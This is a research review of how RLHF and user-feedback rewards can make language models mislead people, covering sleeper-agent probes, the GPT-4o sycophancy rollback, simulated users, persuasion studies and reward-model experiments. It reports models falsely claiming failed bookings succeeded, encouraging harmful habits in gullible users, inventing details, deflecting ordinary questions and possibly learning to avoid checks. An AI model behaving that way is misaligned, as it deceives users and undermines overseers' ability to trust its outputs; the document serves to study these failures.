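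This supports the explanation that the reward caused the change. In the reading task, however, the correctness reward depended only on which option the model chose, so nothing in the training improved its arguments. Evaluators generally found them unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counted as not approving. Comparing this reward with rewards that score the argument therefore shows that an argument becomes more persuasive when the reward depends on it. The comparison can't show what would happen if a reward scored the argument but penalised invented or selective evidence.

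The programming version is easier to interpret because evaluators inspect the same program that earns the reward. Training a model with all the tests as the reward made evaluators more confident and better calibrated. The model trained on only the two easiest tests affected evaluators differently, which suggests that those two tests were a worse reward than the full set.

### The failed probe

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the trained model's errors from its internal activations. Researchers at Anthropic had already done this with "sleeper agents", models that developers deliberately train to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. They recorded a model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to whether it was a helpful AI, subtracted one from the other and used the difference as a detector. Its AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random bad output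 a higher suspicion score than a random good one, was 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wen and colleagues replaced the simple difference with a small neural network and searched for the settings that worked best. Their probe detected the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on their own model. They conclude that deliberately trained misbehaviour is a poor test for methods meant to detect unintended misbehaviour.

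The probe may also have failed for the simpler reason that there was no signal to find. A sleeper agent has to register the trigger to act on it, so its activations contain a signal, but a model that gives a wrong answer because it can't solve the problem may have no internal sign that the answer is wrong. We therefore can't tell from the probe's failure whether the trained model was hiding errors it could recognise or was unaware of them.

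### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

Chandna and colleagues meant to build on the experiment and began by re-running the reading task with the general reward. As in the original training, the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original team hadn't known that the starting model they released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

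When there are two options in random order, always choosing the same letter gives an accuracy of about 50%. In the original experiment, the model's accuracy went from about 52% before RLHF to about 50% after it, so it did little better than guessing both times. This makes it less surprising that RLHF didn't improve the model's reading, because the model may never have been able to do the task.

Chandna and colleagues found a likely reason in the code, which kept only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens at once, but that is still 8.5 times what the code kept. They gave GPT-4o both versions of each story, and for 86 to 88% of questions it judged that the short version didn't contain enough to settle the answer unambiguously. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly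 when it had the full story, so its judgement deserves some trust.

The reward model had even less information, because it received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. It therefore could not check quotations, and it could tell a correct answer from a well-argued wrong one only by how plausible each sounded. Training could still improve the argument, and inventing a quotation carried no penalty.

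Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix does list the training inputs for the reading task without the story. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received the first 482 tokens, so a reader could easily assume the list is abbreviated.

Accuracy rose when Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness, but this doesn't contradict the evidence that the stories were too short for the model to answer more than a few of the questions. If this run used the same shortened stories, and the model learned to answer every question that GPT-4o considered answerable and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be 56 or 57%, four or five points above the starting level. On 160 questions that is only about seven more correct answers, which could be chance. A larger rise is also possible, because a story's opening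 may make one option more likely without showing which is correct, and correct options may differ in style from wrong ones.

If the model trained on correctness was also given the shortened stories, the missing text alone did not make arguments persuasive, because that model generally wrote unconvincing ones. The persuasive arguments appeared when a reward model scored them.

### What the repaired experiment shows

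For their repaired version, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could read more text, so they switched from Llama 2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can read 128,000 tokens. They also had the model reason before choosing an option, whereas in the original experiment it chose first and then justified its choice. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to giving the policy shortened stories and the reward model no story.

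| Run | Story given to the policy | Story given to the reward model | Accuracy before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 2 | first 482 tokens | none | about 52% → about 50% |
| Repaired, Llama 3.1 | full | full | 49% → 72% |
| Shortened again, Llama 3.1 | shortened | none | stayed close to 50% |

In the repaired run, accuracy rose along with the proxy reward. Guessing would have kept accuracy near 50%, so the model must have learned to use the story. A small part of the gain may come from formatting, because some responses early in training ran out of space before they reached an answer.

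Comparing the two Llama 3.1 runs isolates the effect of the missing text. The model learned to find answers in the stories when it was given them in full, but learned very little otherwise. This is good evidence that an imperfect reward model can still improve accuracy when both it and the policy have the necessary information.

The comparison explains the original result less well. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the proxy reward together with a fall in accuracy. They found none by that definition even when they shortened the stories again, so the shortening alone can't have caused it. The new model or the new prompts must have mattered too, but they didn't test these separately because each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors. Yet their summary attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text.

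Chandna and colleagues' definition is also narrower than the question Wen and colleagues asked. Accuracy in the original experiment fell by only about two points, but it had little room to fall because the model was close to guessing from the start. The more important finding was that approval rose without any improvement in accuracy. Chandna and colleagues' note on their charts implies that the proxy reward rose in every run. If so, the run with shortened stories still raised the proxy reward without improving accuracy much, which counts as reward hacking under the usual definition.

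The new prompts also told the model that a fact checker would mark each quotation as a match or a mismatch with the story, and that it would lose credit for mismatches. They instructed the reward model not to trust unmatched quotations. Invented quotations were one of the ways the original model misled people, so this change went well beyond restoring the missing text. It may be a sensible precaution for any real system, but it makes it harder to tell which repair was responsible for the result.

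Finally, Chandna and colleagues did not ask people to judge any answers, so they did not test whether RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. They argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, and that their repaired model no longer exploited its reward model. But the repaired model still answered 28% of questions wrongly. If the reward model scored fluent wrong answers higher than clumsy ones, training could have made those errors more persuasive while making them rarer.

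Suppose evaluators approved 45% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from 23% to 18%. People would see fewer convincing errors overall, but each error would be harder to catch. Only another human study could show whether this happened.

### Was the misleading behaviour unintended?

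The two teams also disagree about what kind of experiment it was. Wen and colleagues use "sophistry" to mean misleading people about whether an answer is correct. They call it unintended when it results from ordinary training, and intended when researchers induce it on purpose, for example by training on deceptive examples, telling the model to deceive or designing a reward for it to exploit. The sleeper agents are examples of the intended kind, as is the part of their study where Sharma and colleagues explicitly told a model to be persuasive when defending misconceptions. Wen and colleagues say their experiment demonstrated the unintended kind because it used a standard RLHF pipeline.

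Chandna and colleagues argue that a setup in which neither model can determine the answer is closer to the intended one, because persuasion is then the main way to earn a higher reward. They accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users. But they doubt that this experiment measures how strong the incentive is when paid annotators supply the feedback.

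The original team replied that the flaws in the rewards were part of the design. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long document. They also said they had never rewarded, demonstrated or asked for deception, and argued that a flawed reward alone shouldn't make an experiment count as intentional. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this, though leading laboratories may have enough.

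The defence of the reward model is partly convincing. Real raters often can't check everything an answer claims, and partial observability makes this worse when the model acts out of their sight. In this experiment, the policy was trained with a reward model that had no access to the story, but the arguments it learned also persuaded evaluators who could look things up in the full text, and they approved more wrong answers after RLHF.

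The reward model was weaker than the judges it was supposed to imitate. The team pointed to earlier studies in which human judges also lacked the full story. Chandna and colleagues point out that in at least one of those studies, the judges had other help, including debates between opposing models and a tool that verified quotations. A rater's lack of time also doesn't explain why the policy saw only a tenth of the story. A company might shorten its inputs to save money, but it would have little reason to train a reading model on questions whose answers it had cut from the text.

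The paper describes its training as standard practice, which is also hard to reconcile with calling the flaws a deliberate part of the design. The experiment is easier to defend as a demonstration of what can happen under weak supervision than as an estimate of what RLHF usually does.

### What remains of each result

The human measurements for QuALITY remain valid because no fault in the training code changes what people saw or how they judged it. They approved the same wrong options more often when the argument came from the RLHF-trained model. The experiment therefore shows that optimising a score for arguments can make false conclusions more convincing, at least when the training gives the model little chance of finding the truth.

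This task no longer provides good support for the broader conclusion that ordinary RLHF makes models more persuasive without making them more accurate. The repaired run showed a large gain in accuracy with the general reward. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the task-specific version, but its reward model had also learned to score arguments without seeing the story, so the same objection applies. The rises of about 24 points are not a reliable basis for predicting how a production system would behave.

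The re-examination casts less doubt on the APPS result. Chandna and colleagues found that training cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, but this affected only about 30 to 35% of prompts. Training also limited programs to 384 tokens, which they suggest could have encouraged denser code that was harder to read. They did not expect these limits to explain most of the effect. They checked that the starting model performed about as well as the original paper reported, but they did not retrain it.

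The run trained on true correctness gives another reason to doubt that the length limits explain the result. Its programs misled evaluators far less. If that run had the same limits, it faced the same pressure to write dense code, so the difference would have to come from rewarding all the tests instead of the two easiest.

Even so, the programming experiment is narrower than its usual description as a test of RLHF suggests. The researchers used a program as the reward because its results resembled the checks that people make, and they did not train a reward model on preferences. The experiment shows that a model can learn to satisfy a superficial check and then pass similar checks by people, even when its code fails more thorough tests.

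## Training on users' approval and on persuasion

The freelancers in the reading experiment judged answers to questions from a dataset, and they earned more when their judgments were correct. Chatbot users who click thumbs-up are judging replies to their own questions, and nobody checks whether they are right. These clicks are attractive training data because they cost the developer nothing and keep arriving as long as people use the product.

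### How a user's click differs from an annotator's judgement

Users know what they meant to ask, which gives them an advantage over paid annotators such as the InstructGPT labellers, who had to guess. But a user who bases a question on a false belief will also judge the answer by that belief. Suppose one person in five thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A randomly chosen annotator would have a 20% chance of believing this, but nearly everyone who asks why the wall is visible from so far away would believe it.

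Users also react before they know the consequences. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can reward an encouraging answer months before finding out whether it was good advice. Annotators don't see the consequences either, but they have no personal stake in the decision, and the developer can give them written instructions on what to look for.

A model also has more information about a user than about an annotator. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so training can teach it to exploit only the weaknesses that annotators have on average. A user's messages, and any notes the chatbot keeps about the user, may reveal how that person will react. The main exception to this difference is when annotators hold the conversations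 themselves.

A thumbs-up click rates a single reply without comparing it to another, so developers can't directly apply the usual method of fitting a reward model to pairs. They have to predict the clicks with a separate score or use a method that learns from unpaired good and bad examples.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first account of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for making the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

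The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI already trained on a mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The first post describes user clicks as an established part of how the company teaches its models, so the April signal probably extended earlier practice. Neither post gives the weight of the new signal.

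Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company launched the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well.

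The A/B tests were badly suited to catching this problem. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If training rewards favourable clicks, a successful run should produce more of them whether or not the answers have improved. The tests can then show that training worked, but not whether clicks were a good thing to train on.

OpenAI can report from its own records what the update contained, how the tests turned out and when it withdrew the model, but its explanation for the sycophancy is less certain. Its "early assessment" was that the changes combined "may have played a part". It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had also seen cases where stored information about a user made sycophancy worse, but had no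 evidence that this happens generally.

A new signal could have this effect if it is given enough weight. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply half a point below a balanced one, while the click signal scores it one point above. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering reply is still 0.2 points behind. The two replies tie when clicks make up one third, and at 40% the flattering reply is 0.1 points ahead, so training starts to favour it. Several small changes could also add up in this way, even if each one looks harmless when tested alone.

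These numbers are invented, and OpenAI published none that could replace them. It didn't report training the same model without the thumbs-up signal, which would have tested its explanation directly. The rollback doesn't show which change was responsible, because it removed all of them at once. The posts also don't give a measured rate of sycophancy before and after the update. The incident is good evidence that a model can pass a leading developer's tests, please its trial users and still be too sycophantic to keep, but it is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal was the cause. It also provides little evidence about false answers, since the faults OpenAI describes mostly concern emotional support and advice.

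Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes run an opt-in trial before release. In the first post, OpenAI also planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with advice that people come to regret, but not with false beliefs that they never discover.

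### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Five months before the GPT-4o incident, Williams and colleagues had published an experiment on what user feedback can teach a model. They used simulated users, because repeatedly deploying a model that might become harmful would have been expensive and ethically difficult. In most of their tests the "user" was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, which they prompted to take the user's perspective and rate replies from 1 to 10. They built four settings:

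| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice on a risky activity | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
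| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The policy was also Llama 3 8B, in a version already trained for safety, and it behaved well in nearly all of these settings at the start. In each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained on both with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which doesn't need paired comparisons. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

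The booking setting is the closest example of a convincing false answer. The user can't see that the tool returned an error, so the model gets a good rating for falsely reporting success. This is another case of partial observability, and it would affect a paid annotator who saw only the conversation as much as it affects a user.

In the therapy setting, not every user would realistically reward encouragement of a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into a "gameable" group, who reward such replies, and the rest, who don't. The policy saw short background notes on each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave appropriately with everyone else.

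The rarity of gameable users gives little protection because the policy chooses a reply for each prompt separately. Suppose encouragement scores one point above good advice with the 2% of users who are gameable and one point below it with everyone else. Averaged over all users, the gap is $0.02-0.98=-0.96$, which favors good advice. If the prompt reveals which group the user belongs to, however, the best strategy is to encourage the 2% and give good advice to the other 98%. This would still be true if only 0.2% of users were gameable, although in practice training also needs enough examples to find the pattern.

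The policy can also identify gameable users by a trait unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned this pattern faster than it had with the descriptions of gullible users. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the policy had to tell them apart from how the conversation went. It made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

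### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety benchmarks, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the model safer than it was.

They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They compared several versions of this filter, including one that gave the model a list of principles, one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking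 instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often failed to flag this, although it had access to the error message and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

In the therapy and politics settings, the conversations that passed the filter were mostly harmless, but the policy still learned to give harmful replies. Williams and colleagues suggest that it learned from borderline cases the filter had accepted. Removing the worst examples doesn't change the reward, so the most encouraging of the remaining replies still get the highest ratings.

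General benchmarks didn't reliably detect the problem. The researchers ran two of the sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues and a test for toxic language. Training often didn't change the scores, even when every simulated user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model scored the same as the original model. A benchmark that doesn't contain the cue for harmful behaviour is unlikely to trigger it. Checking samples from the training conversations works better, but only the developer has access to them.

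The simulation shows that this behaviour can emerge, but it doesn't measure how common it would be among real users. The researchers designed the incentives by making the booking tool always fail and the risky activities always go well, and they acknowledge that both are unrealistic. The policy and most of the simulated users were built on the same model, which may have made it easier for the policy to find replies that the users would rate highly, though the Gemma results make this less of a concern.

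### Rewarding a change of mind

A thumbs-up signal rewards sycophancy, or agreement with what the user already thinks. A reward for persuasion does almost the opposite, because it rewards changing what people think, but it might still favour falsehoods if they help to win the argument.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured this with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues and contained 466,769 checkable claims. One version of GPT-4o extracted the claims, and another version with web search rated their accuracy. On a sample of 198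 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

To optimise for persuasion, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive, a method called best-of-N sampling. For comparison, they fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

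In two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, the two methods had different effects:

| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Picking replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.89 points |

The reward model made conversations more persuasive and slightly less accurate. It increased the persuasiveness of commercial models by less, 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing between them to matter much.

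Prompting had a larger effect on accuracy. The most persuasive of eight instructions told the model to present lots of high-quality facts and evidence. Compared with the other instructions, it lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Nobody had asked these models to make anything up, and no reward changed between the two conditions. A plausible explanation is that the models started guessing when they ran out of accurate facts to supply, but the study didn't test this.

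The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI hasn't published enough about that training to show which reward, if any, was responsible.

### Did the falsehoods do the persuading?

The most persuasive conversations contained more false claims, but also more accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used the results to identify the combinations of model, prompt and training that should persuade best. Conversations using these combinations contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is roughly 6.6 false claims instead of 0.9, and 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7. Either increase could explain the extra persuasion.

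The researchers tried to separate the two by telling the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to use fabricated information. Its persuasiveness fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra inaccurate claim in every 40.

When the total number of claims was held constant in a statistical comparison of all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. This suggests that false claims were a by-product of making more claims and didn't persuade better than true ones. They may still have had an effect, because if a false claim persuades as well as a true one, a model that has run out of true claims can become more persuasive by adding false ones.

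A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It fact-checked conversations in which either people or language models did the persuading. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If only accurate claims had persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have explained more of the variation than the total number did. In individual conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion.

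Participants were also very poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. The study didn't assign true and false claims at random, so these associations don't prove that the two had the same effect. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so a persuasive model doesn't have to be inaccurate.

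### Which results apply to ordinary RLHF

None of these experiments used ordinary RLHF with paid annotators' comparisons. The GPT-4o update comes closest because it used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, but OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy to signals it had added. If OpenAI is right, the primary reward had been discouraging sycophancy, although the company doesn't say how it produced that reward.

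Williams and colleagues trained on simulated user ratings, but they expect annotators to be exploitable too. The false booking reports could arise with any rater who can't see the error. Models can learn to target individuals only from users' feedback, or from annotators who chat with the model themselves. In the 2025 persuasion study, the reward was a predicted change of opinion, which a standard preference label doesn't measure. The reward model also selected replies without changing the policy. The 2026 study didn't train models for persuasion, but its finding about undetected falsehoods is still relevant to ordinary RLHF, because annotators who don't check claims are in much the same position as its participants.

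## What happens when only the reward is changed

Researchers can isolate the effect of the reward by training copies of one model that differ only in their reward. The effect is harder to separate in OpenAI's April 2025 update, which combined several changes, and in comparisons between an open model's checkpoints, where the prompts and data also changed.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the reward in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion) on the same example conversations to produce two policies. They then trained each policy against two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, with three runs for each of the four combinations.

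The researchers had to train the two reward models on different amounts of data to make them equally accurate. With 20,000 preference pairs each, the Qwen reward model ranked 86.6% of unseen pairs correctly and the Llama one 79.7%. They therefore trained the Qwen model on only 3,000 pairs and chose a version of each model with 79.8% accuracy. The reward models still differed in their pretraining and amount of preference data, so the experiment can show that the choice of reward matters, but not why these two give high scores to different things. The Qwen policy moved about equally far from its starting point under both reward models, with KL divergences of 112 and 119, so the distance it moved can't explain its results.

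### Invented details and unanswered questions

To test for fabrication, the researchers asked each policy about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist. One question asked for the main provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest response says that the model can't verify the item. The researchers also asked 300 ordinary factual questions with known answers. They had a language model label the responses, giving it those answers and telling it which items were fictional. A manual check of 50 labels found one borderline error.

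In the table, the share of invented details comes from the questions about nonexistent things, and the other three columns come from the ordinary questions. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct and unanswered ones.

| Policy | Training reward | Invented details | Unanswered | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none yet | 83% | 10% | 41% | 49% |
| Qwen | Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% | 35% | 55% |
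| Qwen | Llama reward model | 17% | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| Llama | none yet | 95% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| Llama | Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Llama | Llama reward model | 30% | 98% | 2% | about 0% |

The same Qwen policy ended up inventing details in 97% of cases under one reward model and 17% under the other, which is strong evidence that the reward can control how often a model makes things up.

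It is much weaker evidence that the reward creates the habit. Before this training, the policies already invented details 83% and 95% of the time. The Qwen reward model added 14 and 5 percentage points to these rates, while the Llama reward model removed about 65 points from each. So the reward mostly preserved or suppressed a habit the policies had picked up before reinforcement learning. This fits Naboulsi's finding that fabricated citations mostly appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

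On the ordinary questions, training against the Qwen reward model did increase wrong answers, by 6 points for the Qwen policy and 16 points for the Llama policy. The Llama policy started answering about half of the questions it had left unanswered, but it got fewer right overall.

The policies trained against the Llama reward model made few errors because they rarely answered. When asked a factual question, they typically explained how to look up the answer. The Qwen policy was somewhat selective about which questions it answered. It was right on 64% of the questions it still answered, compared with 46% before, but it lost half of its correct answers, and the Llama policy lost nearly all of its own. Judged only by the number of false statements, these policies would rank as the most honest in the experiment, but they are of little use to someone who wants to know a fact.

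The reward models' scores mostly explain the split. On responses from the starting policies, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations higher than admissions of uncertainty. On the Qwen policy's responses, the Llama reward model scored the two about equally before training, but it scored invented details about half a standard deviation lower by the end of training.

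One of the four combinations doesn't fit. Figures in the paper's appendix imply that, before training, the Llama reward model scored the Llama policy's replies with invented details 0.56 standard deviations above its honest ones, yet training cut the share of invented replies from 95% to 30%. The gap may be unreliable, because the policy invented details so often that it left at most about 15 honest replies to compare. The policies also never trained on these questions. Their training prompts rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions, so they must have learned to deflect on ordinary requests and carried the habit into the test. A reward gap measured on one kind of question may therefore not predict the effect of training on other kinds.

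### How much of the gain was real

Economists use "rent" for income that someone obtains without creating anything of value. Wang and colleagues use the word for proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't back. Their gold reward is the average score of two larger reward models with about 8 billion parameters each. They put the proxy score $z_p$ and gold score $z_g$ on the same scale, measured in standard deviations of the starting policies' responses. The rent of a response is $z_p-z_g$, and the share of a policy's improvement that is rent is

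$$\text{capture index}=1-\frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change since the start of training. If the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 0.4, or 40%. An index of 0 means that the whole gain was real, and an index above 1 means that true quality fell.

After 600 steps, the index was 41% for the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model and 43% for the one trained against the Llama reward model. For the Llama policy, the figures were 61% and 66%, respectively. The researchers attribute these higher figures to the Llama policy starting out weaker, which left it less real quality to gain. The two Qwen results are almost identical, although one policy fabricated nearly everything and the other seldom answered, so a single measure of overoptimisation can fail to distinguish between very different failures.

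The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. In one run it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising, so nearly all the later proxy gains came without any improvement in the gold score. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for preventing a collapse. The largest decline in the gold score across the four combinations was 0.10 standard deviations.

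To find out what produced the rent, they removed one feature at a time from the responses, left the rest of the text unchanged and scored them again. Removing headings, lists and other formatting eliminated 35% of the rent when both the policy and the reward model were built on Qwen, but at most 4% under the Llama reward model. This is more direct evidence of a reward for formatting than a comparison of checkpoints can give, and it shows that the reward varies greatly in size. Longer responses were associated with another 14 to 30% of the rent, though this estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting. Together, formatting rules and length left at least half of the rent unexplained.

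### Why sycophancy did not grow

The researchers also asked the factual questions with the user suggesting a wrong answer but saying they weren't sure. Counting only responses that chose either the correct answer or the suggested one, they measured how much the suggestion raised the wrong answer's share. Before reinforcement learning, the share rose by 57 percentage points for the Qwen policy and 64 for the Llama policy. Afterwards, it rose by between 49 and 67 points. The rise changed by less than 10 points for every combination of policy and reward model, although the Llama policy trained against the Llama reward model answered so few questions that its figure is very uncertain.

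The reward models did not consistently favor or penalize responses that followed the wrong suggestion. They scored these responses between 0.21 standard deviations lower and 0.18 higher than responses that didn't follow it. The gold reward scored them 0.40 to 1.43 lower, so these were real errors. By the covariance theorem, training should therefore have had little effect on how often the model followed suggestions.

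Training with a reward model that can't detect false agreement leaves the language model about as sycophantic as before, which may be very sycophantic. Wang and colleagues suspect that sycophancy would have grown under a reward model that scored agreement higher, as some do, but they didn't train with one.

### Occasional checks against a better reward

If a better judge exists but is too expensive to score every response, a developer could use it on a random sample. Wang and colleagues tried this with the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model. With probability $p$, a response received a different reward:

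$$z_g-F\max(0,\;\text{rent}-\tau)$$

The researchers replaced the proxy score with the gold score and fined any rent above a tolerance $\tau$ at rate $F$. Only one in ten starting responses exceeded $\tau$. The researchers varied $p$ and $F$ but kept their product at 1, so the expected fine for a given response stayed the same. Two language models from an unrelated family then compared the trained policy's responses with those from before reinforcement learning.

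| Training condition | Responses checked | Fine rate | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | none | 66.6% |
| Random checks | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random checks | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Random checks | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Random checks without a fine | 5% | none | 68.0% |
| Targeted checks | 8% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Gold score for every response | 100% | none | 75.7% |
| Penalty for length | 0% | none | 60.4% |
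| Lower score of two reward models | 0% | none | 61.4% |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. The preference rate rose by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5) for every tenfold increase in the share of responses checked. Rare large penalties probably make training less stable because a few penalized responses dominate the updates they appear in.

Targeted checks applied to responses that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama one did. Each targeted check improved quality about as much as a random one. The researchers had set the threshold to check 5% of responses, but the share rose to 8% because the reward models' scores diverged more as the policy changed. The researchers also found slightly more responses than expected just below the threshold. This may be an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid checks, but the excess could be chance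 when compared with random checks, which had no threshold to avoid.

A length penalty and an ensemble of two reward models, both common fixes, did worse than no checks at all. The length penalty cut the average response from 424 tokens to 152 but raised the capture index from 41% to 60%. The ensemble, which used the lower of the two models' scores, produced responses averaging 728 tokens. Neither reward model could verify facts, so the ensemble couldn't either.

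The ensemble also exposes a weakness in the gold reward. Its gold score was slightly higher than that of training without checks (1.78 compared with 1.67), but the language-model judges preferred its responses less often. No human rated the responses. The two gold models belong to the same series and their scores correlate at 0.925, so they are not independent measures of quality. They also supplied the labels used to train the proxies. If they too give higher scores to confident wording, as Fein and colleagues found in other recent reward models, the capture index counts the resulting gain in score as a real improvement.

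The fabrication rates are more trustworthy because they don't depend on the gold reward. But the researchers measured fabrication only in policies trained without checks, so the higher preference rates in the table don't establish that random checks reduce invented details. They also didn't test policies larger than 2 billion parameters.

### A reward for accurate confidence

If ordinary rewards encourage overconfidence, a reward that scores confidence should reduce it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence $q$, from 0 to 1, along with each answer. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

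$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one given with 90% confidence costs 0.81. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2\;=\;p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the model gets the highest reward by stating its confidence honestly. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 if the model states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

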